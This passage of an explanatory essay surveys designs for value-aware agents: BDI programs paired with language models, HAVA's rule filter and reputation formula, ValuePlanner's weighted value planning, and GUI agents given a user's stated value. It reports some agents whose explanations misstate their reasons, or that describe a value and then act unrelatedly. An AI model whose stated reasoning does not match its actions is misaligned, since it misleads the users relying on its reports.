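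Some of these errors involve only capital letters or quotation marks and are simple to clean up, but others change the meaning. The models tended to misclassify questions phrased as instructions, so "tell me if the doctor has called" could leave a care robot with the belief that the doctor has called. Translation in the other direction can make an explanation inaccurate. A program may correctly identify cost and healthiness as its reasons for choosing the frozen meal, but the language model may then present the choice as a matter of taste. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge the risk and list "no control guarantee" among the drawbacks of pairing a BDI agent with a language model.

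*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) divides the work similarly for a simulated child that helpline trainees practise with. A BDI system tracks the child's state, while a language model interprets the trainee's words and phrases the replies. Adding the language model made the child more believable and improved trainees' attitudes, with weaker evidence that it made them more engaged. The paper recommends adding a language model to a structured BDI system rather than replacing the system with one, partly because of language models' biases.

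A language model can also write plans. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025) extends AgentSpeak(L) to allow this. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) adds language-model calls to ASTRA, another agent language, and reports that there has been little work of this kind. With such an extension, the care robot might get a plan for serving stew, and the program could check that the plan uses only actions the robot can perform. But like any plan composed on the spot, it would still need value annotations from a person or from the model.

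Of these BDI designs, the one in Gatti's *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps* is the closest to a value-aware agent. Its agents talk through ChatBDI and act according to a simulated personality and mood. A programmer could probably replace the traits with values, and the language model would still have no part in weighing them.

### Hard rules around a learner

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, start from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. They divide norms into two groups. People write the legal and safety norms as rules, while a network learns unwritten social norms, such as how sharply drivers usually accelerate, from records of behaviour. If the learner picks an action that the written rules forbid, a filter carries out the closest permitted action instead. The learner can break the social norms, but this lowers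 its "reputation", a number *w* between 0 and 1:

$$w_{t+1} = \min\{w_t + \alpha(e^{w_t} - 1) + 0.001,\ \delta_t\}$$

Here *δ* measures the chosen action's compliance with whichever of the two groups of norms it complied with less, and *α* sets how quickly the agent's reputation recovers from a violation. A serious violation reduces *δ*, and therefore the reputation, to 0. If *α* is 10, successive compliant actions then raise the reputation to 0.001, 0.012, about 0.13 and 1. If *α* is 0.1, recovery takes 45 compliant actions. The program multiplies rewards by the reputation and increases penalties as the reputation falls. At a reputation of 0.3, a reward of 10 becomes 3 and a penalty of 1 becomes 1.7.

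In a small example, an agent can take a short cut across a lawn or go round it, and the social norms discourage the short cut. The table shows the total reward for each route, with later rewards counting slightly less.

| *α* | Route with the worst violation | Route with a milder violation | Route round the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.2 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

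The agent goes round the lawn only if *α* is low enough, so the designer's choice of *α* determines whether the agent is better off breaking a social norm.

In the main experiment, a simulated car has to cross a junction quickly. The written rules cover the speed limit and priority. The network learned normal driving from simulated human drivers, who took 217 to 225 time steps to cross. With only the written rules, the car accelerated abruptly and finished in about 150 steps. With only the learned norms, it endangered other vehicles by driving through the junction without stopping, and so finished in about 160. With both, and *α* at 0.1, it finished in 225 steps on average and departed from the social norms by an average of 0.8 km/h.

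A statistical test found no difference between this driving and that of the simulated humans (p = 0.42). Varys and colleagues take this as proof that the two are indistinguishable, but a test can miss a real difference. The car that had only learned norms also had no filter to stop it, so its dangerous crossing doesn't show that learning from data must lead to such behaviour. The experiment does support the filter, which prevents the car from carrying out any action that the written rules forbid, however badly it has learned.

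The simulator gives the filter every vehicle's exact position. A real car would probably need a trained network to find other vehicles in camera images, and the filter couldn't protect a cyclist the network missed. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour that is legal but antisocial. If the recorded drivers cut in aggressively, the car may learn to do the same. HAVA stores norms but not the values behind them, so it can't use those values to judge a case that neither group of norms covers.

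Designers can also write values into the reward itself. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), an autonomous vehicle learns different behaviour depending on how safety, achievement and comfort are ordered. The paper's proof concerns the incentive, so it doesn't cover mistakes in how the reward measures safety. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* discusses training language-model agents with reward functions that explicitly encode moral values. It describes this approach as more transparent and cheaper than learning from people's ratings, but also too simple and inflexible. The finished agent may contain no copy of its reward function, so somebody still has to test what it learned.

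### How ValuePlanner turns values into goals

ValuePlanner gives a language model a much larger part in choosing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, designed it for a character who lives in a simulated home and must decide what to do without instructions. They adapt Schwartz's ten values to a home with one occupant. They keep hedonism, stimulation and achievement, and split security into one value for the body and one for the surroundings. They merge benevolence and conformity into "stewardship" (looking after the home), and drop power, tradition and universalism. Self-direction is mostly implicit in an autonomous agent. A new value, "enrichment", covers the satisfaction of doing everyday things well.

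A written persona gives each of the seven values a weight. The agent's objective is to find the course of action with the largest total gain:

$$\Delta V = \sum_t \sum_i w_i\, \Delta V_{i,t}$$

Here *w* is the weight of value *i*, and Δ*V* on the right is the amount by which step *t* improves that value. These improvements should be the same for every persona, so that only the weights reflect what the agent cares about. The values have no targets, unlike the pizza robot's. Urgency comes from internal states such as energy and hunger, which affect how much an action improves a value.

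Suppose a persona gives stewardship a weight of 0.8, bodily security 0.5 and hedonism 0.3. Wiping a dirty table might add 5 to stewardship, for a score of 0.8 × 5 = 4, and playing a game might add 6 to hedonism, for a score of 1.8. Sleep might add 1 to bodily security when the agent is rested, for a score of 0.5, but 9 when it is exhausted, for a score of 4.5. The agent would clean first when rested and sleep first when exhausted. Zhang and colleagues report a similar change in an "achiever" persona, which slept before pursuing its achievements when it started exhausted.

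The agent works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the weights, the internal state and a list of facts about the home, and proposes a sequence of goals. Each goal describes a lasting result, such as a cup with water in it, and leaves out how to achieve it.
2. The same model, with different instructions, criticises the proposal. It looks for better trade-offs between the values and for inefficient or impossible goals, and the first model revises the sequence. In the main experiments there are four rounds of this.
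3. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, searches for actions that achieve the next goal.
4. The agent carries out the actions. After each success or failure, the language model revises the remaining goals, for example to carry two objects in one trip.

During these steps, the weighted-sum formula is only part of the text that the language model reads. The critic is instructed to estimate the gains and weigh them, but it outputs either an approval or a set of comments. A program calculates the sum only in the evaluation, after GPT-5 has gone through a finished run step by step and scored the change in each value from −10 to 10, giving less credit for repetition.

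The planner provides the firmest guarantee. If the symbolic description of the home is correct, the actions it returns will achieve the goal. Zhang and colleagues also call a failure to find a plan "proof" that the goal is unreachable, but they give the planner only 15 seconds, so it may have run out of time. The description is also fixed, so the planner can't use a bowl as a lid unless the description already allows it. Whether or not the planner finds a plan, the goal may serve the agent's values poorly.

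### Did ValuePlanner choose better, or just do more?

The simulated home has 94 objects and allows 19 kinds of action, such as opening a fridge or reading a book. Zhang and colleagues tested five personas from two starting states each and compared ValuePlanner with four other ways of using a language model. ReAct picks one goal at a time. Plan-and-Solve writes one plan and keeps to it, while Reflexion writes one plan and repairs it after a failure. D2A writes three plans and selects the best.

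| Method | Value gain | Match with persona | Kinds of action used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.50 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.60 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

To measure how well the agent matched its persona, the researchers used a language model to infer the agent's order of values from its actions, then compared this with the true order. A perfect match scores 1.

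ValuePlanner gained 43% more value than D2A, the next best method. But it matched its persona no better than ReAct, which gained less than half as much. For all five methods, the gain divided by the number of kinds of action used is between 1.05 and 1.18, and ValuePlanner's is 1.06. The total adds up over steps, so ValuePlanner's extra gain may come largely from doing more things rather than from choosing them more faithfully.

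Most of the improvement depends on the critic. The gain was 12.42 without it, 14.61 with two rounds of criticism and 17.08 with four. The critic and the final evaluator use the same definitions of the values, so criticism may partly fit the plans to how a language model interprets those definitions. Revising the goals after each step lowered the failure rate from 5.13% to 2.97% but didn't raise the gain, which was 18.30 without these revisions. Scores varied so much that this difference in gain could easily be due to chance.

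Zhang and colleagues also checked the language model's scores against people's judgments. Thirteen participants compared pairs of runs with the same persona and starting state, and picked which run served each value better and which was better overall. There were 20 comparisons, repeated five times, and their answers correlated strongly with the model's scores.

Repeated judgments make the human verdict on each pair steadier, but they don't add new pairs. If the model agreed with people on 17 of 20 pairs, for example, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. The participants also judged only which run was better, while a weighted sum depends on how much better it was. Someone who judges that wiping the table helps stewardship more than playing a game does could accept a gain of either 5 or 2. With the weights above, a rested agent would clean if the gain were 5 but play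 the game if it were 2.

In a second study, people watched 16 of ValuePlanner's runs without being shown the weights and tried to rank the seven values by their importance to the agent. Their 48 rankings were clearly closer to the true order than random rankings, so people can partly recognise the persona from the agent's behaviour. All the runs came from ValuePlanner, so the study can't show that it expresses a persona better than the simpler methods.

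Zhang and colleagues also found that goals serving stewardship tended to serve the security of the surroundings. They take this as a sign that the agent captures the structure of Schwartz's theory. But the definitions of both values mention keeping the home orderly, so a model that only followed the definitions would produce the same correlation.

### A value in a sentence

ValuePlanner at least has a formula for how its weights should combine. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had only a short statement about a user called Sarah. The statement gave her either a value, such as tradition or frugality, or a more concrete preference, such as vegan food, and control runs had neither. The agents had to complete 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight, on copies of real websites. The researchers analysed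 427 completed runs by four agents, including ones that used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and newer models may do better.

The statement did affect behaviour. Agents with the same value or preference followed more similar sequences of actions than agents with different ones (0.17 against 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of steps). Agents told to value universalism often chose organic products, and those told to value tradition often chose family-owned businesses. Agents with no stated value favoured cheap and highly rated options.

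But in some runs the agent wrote about the value and then did something unrelated. One agent reasoned that Sarah's respect for tradition called for a family-owned or long-established café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Others wrote about sustainability and then bought discounted items. When Sarah valued frugality, agents consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable ones without a badge cost less.

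Discount and bestseller badges were also associated with shorter searches. When given a stated value, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.86 on tasks without them. Only six tasks had badges, so other differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap, although the researchers tried to control for them. Runs that followed the stated value took more steps on average than runs that didn't, but the relationship is weak. The paper reports an effect size of 0.13, but calculating it from the paper's test statistic gives about 0.03, meaning that following the value accounts for about 3% of the variation in steps.

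The sentence about Sarah resembles a written value in that a person wrote it, anyone can read it, and changing it tends to change what the agent does. But a BDI program uses a fixed rule to apply a written value to a decision. If frugality is defined as comparing prices, a red badge can't affect the result unless somebody has written a rule about badges. A language model has to work out each time what frugality implies and how much weight to give it. The sentence is therefore better described as a written input to learned values.

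Written principles that developers use only for training are even less like BDI values. Gebreegziabher and colleagues mention Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the critique and revision of a model's answers. Training on the revised answers changes the network's weights. Deleting a principle from the document afterward doesn't change the model until someone retrains it, whereas deleting a value from a BDI program can change the program's next choice. A developer can also include the principles in the model's instructions, where they work like the sentence about Sarah.

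Such a document is still useful because it gives people a standard for judging the model. Tests of whether the model meets that standard have to include the surrounding software, or harness, since changing it alone altered many scores on Agent-ValueBench.

### Does a checkable rule make a checkable agent?

Much of the appeal of combining written values with trained models is that people can check the written rule an agent uses to make choices. Checking the rule is not enough to check the agent, however, because its choices also depend on the scores the rule uses.

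Suppose a language model scores unfamiliar dishes for the care robot and gives the neighbour's stew the same scores it had earlier. The stew again totals 5,712 against the local pizza's 5,951.25, and the robot serves it because the lower total wins. But if the stew is so salty that it lowers this user's health by 20 points instead of raising it by 12, its total should have been 7,248 and the robot should have served the pizza. Checking the rule and the arithmetic wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the error is in the model's health score.

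Hard limits have the same weakness. A rule against serving more than two grams of salt doesn't protect the user if the model estimates 1.5 grams and the portion contains four. The designer can guarantee that the robot's choice follows from its written values only if the scores are right. Even that guarantee doesn't hold for ValuePlanner, because a language model does the weighing as well as the scoring.

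One reply is that a written rule still makes errors easier to find. If the robot records its scores, the user's daughter can see that it counted the stew as healthy and correct that score without changing the weights. This helps considerably with mistakes that people notice and can fix, but less when a meal has already made the user ill.

Programmers' annotations are often unchecked judgments too, but people can review them before the robot uses them. A model scores an unfamiliar dish on the spot, so nobody can review that score first. A designer could have the model score all the known plans in advance and ask a person to check the results. Those scores would be as trustworthy as written ones, but they wouldn't cover unfamiliar dishes such as the stew.

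Testing the model on a sample of dishes would help with new cases. If 300 randomly chosen scores contain no serious error, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such scores are seriously wrong. But a choice between four dishes on seven values uses 28 scores, so at an error rate of 1%, about a quarter of these choices would involve at least one seriously wrong score if the errors are independent. Many of these errors won't change the choice, but an agent that picks the highest total is more likely to pick an overrated dish, as it is with programmers' errors. Unusual dishes are also the hardest to include in the sample.

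A more promising reply is to limit the harm a wrong score can cause. The robot could rely on the model's scores for taste and cost, where a mistake leads to a mediocre dinner, but require separate evidence for anything that could seriously harm the user. For the stew, this might be a salt measurement and the neighbour's answer about allergens. Without that evidence, the robot wouldn't serve the stew, however highly the model scored it. HAVA's filter works similarly in the simulator, because its limits don't depend on what the learner has learned. The robot would still depend on the measurement and the neighbour's answer being right, and it would reject some good stews when the neighbour was out.
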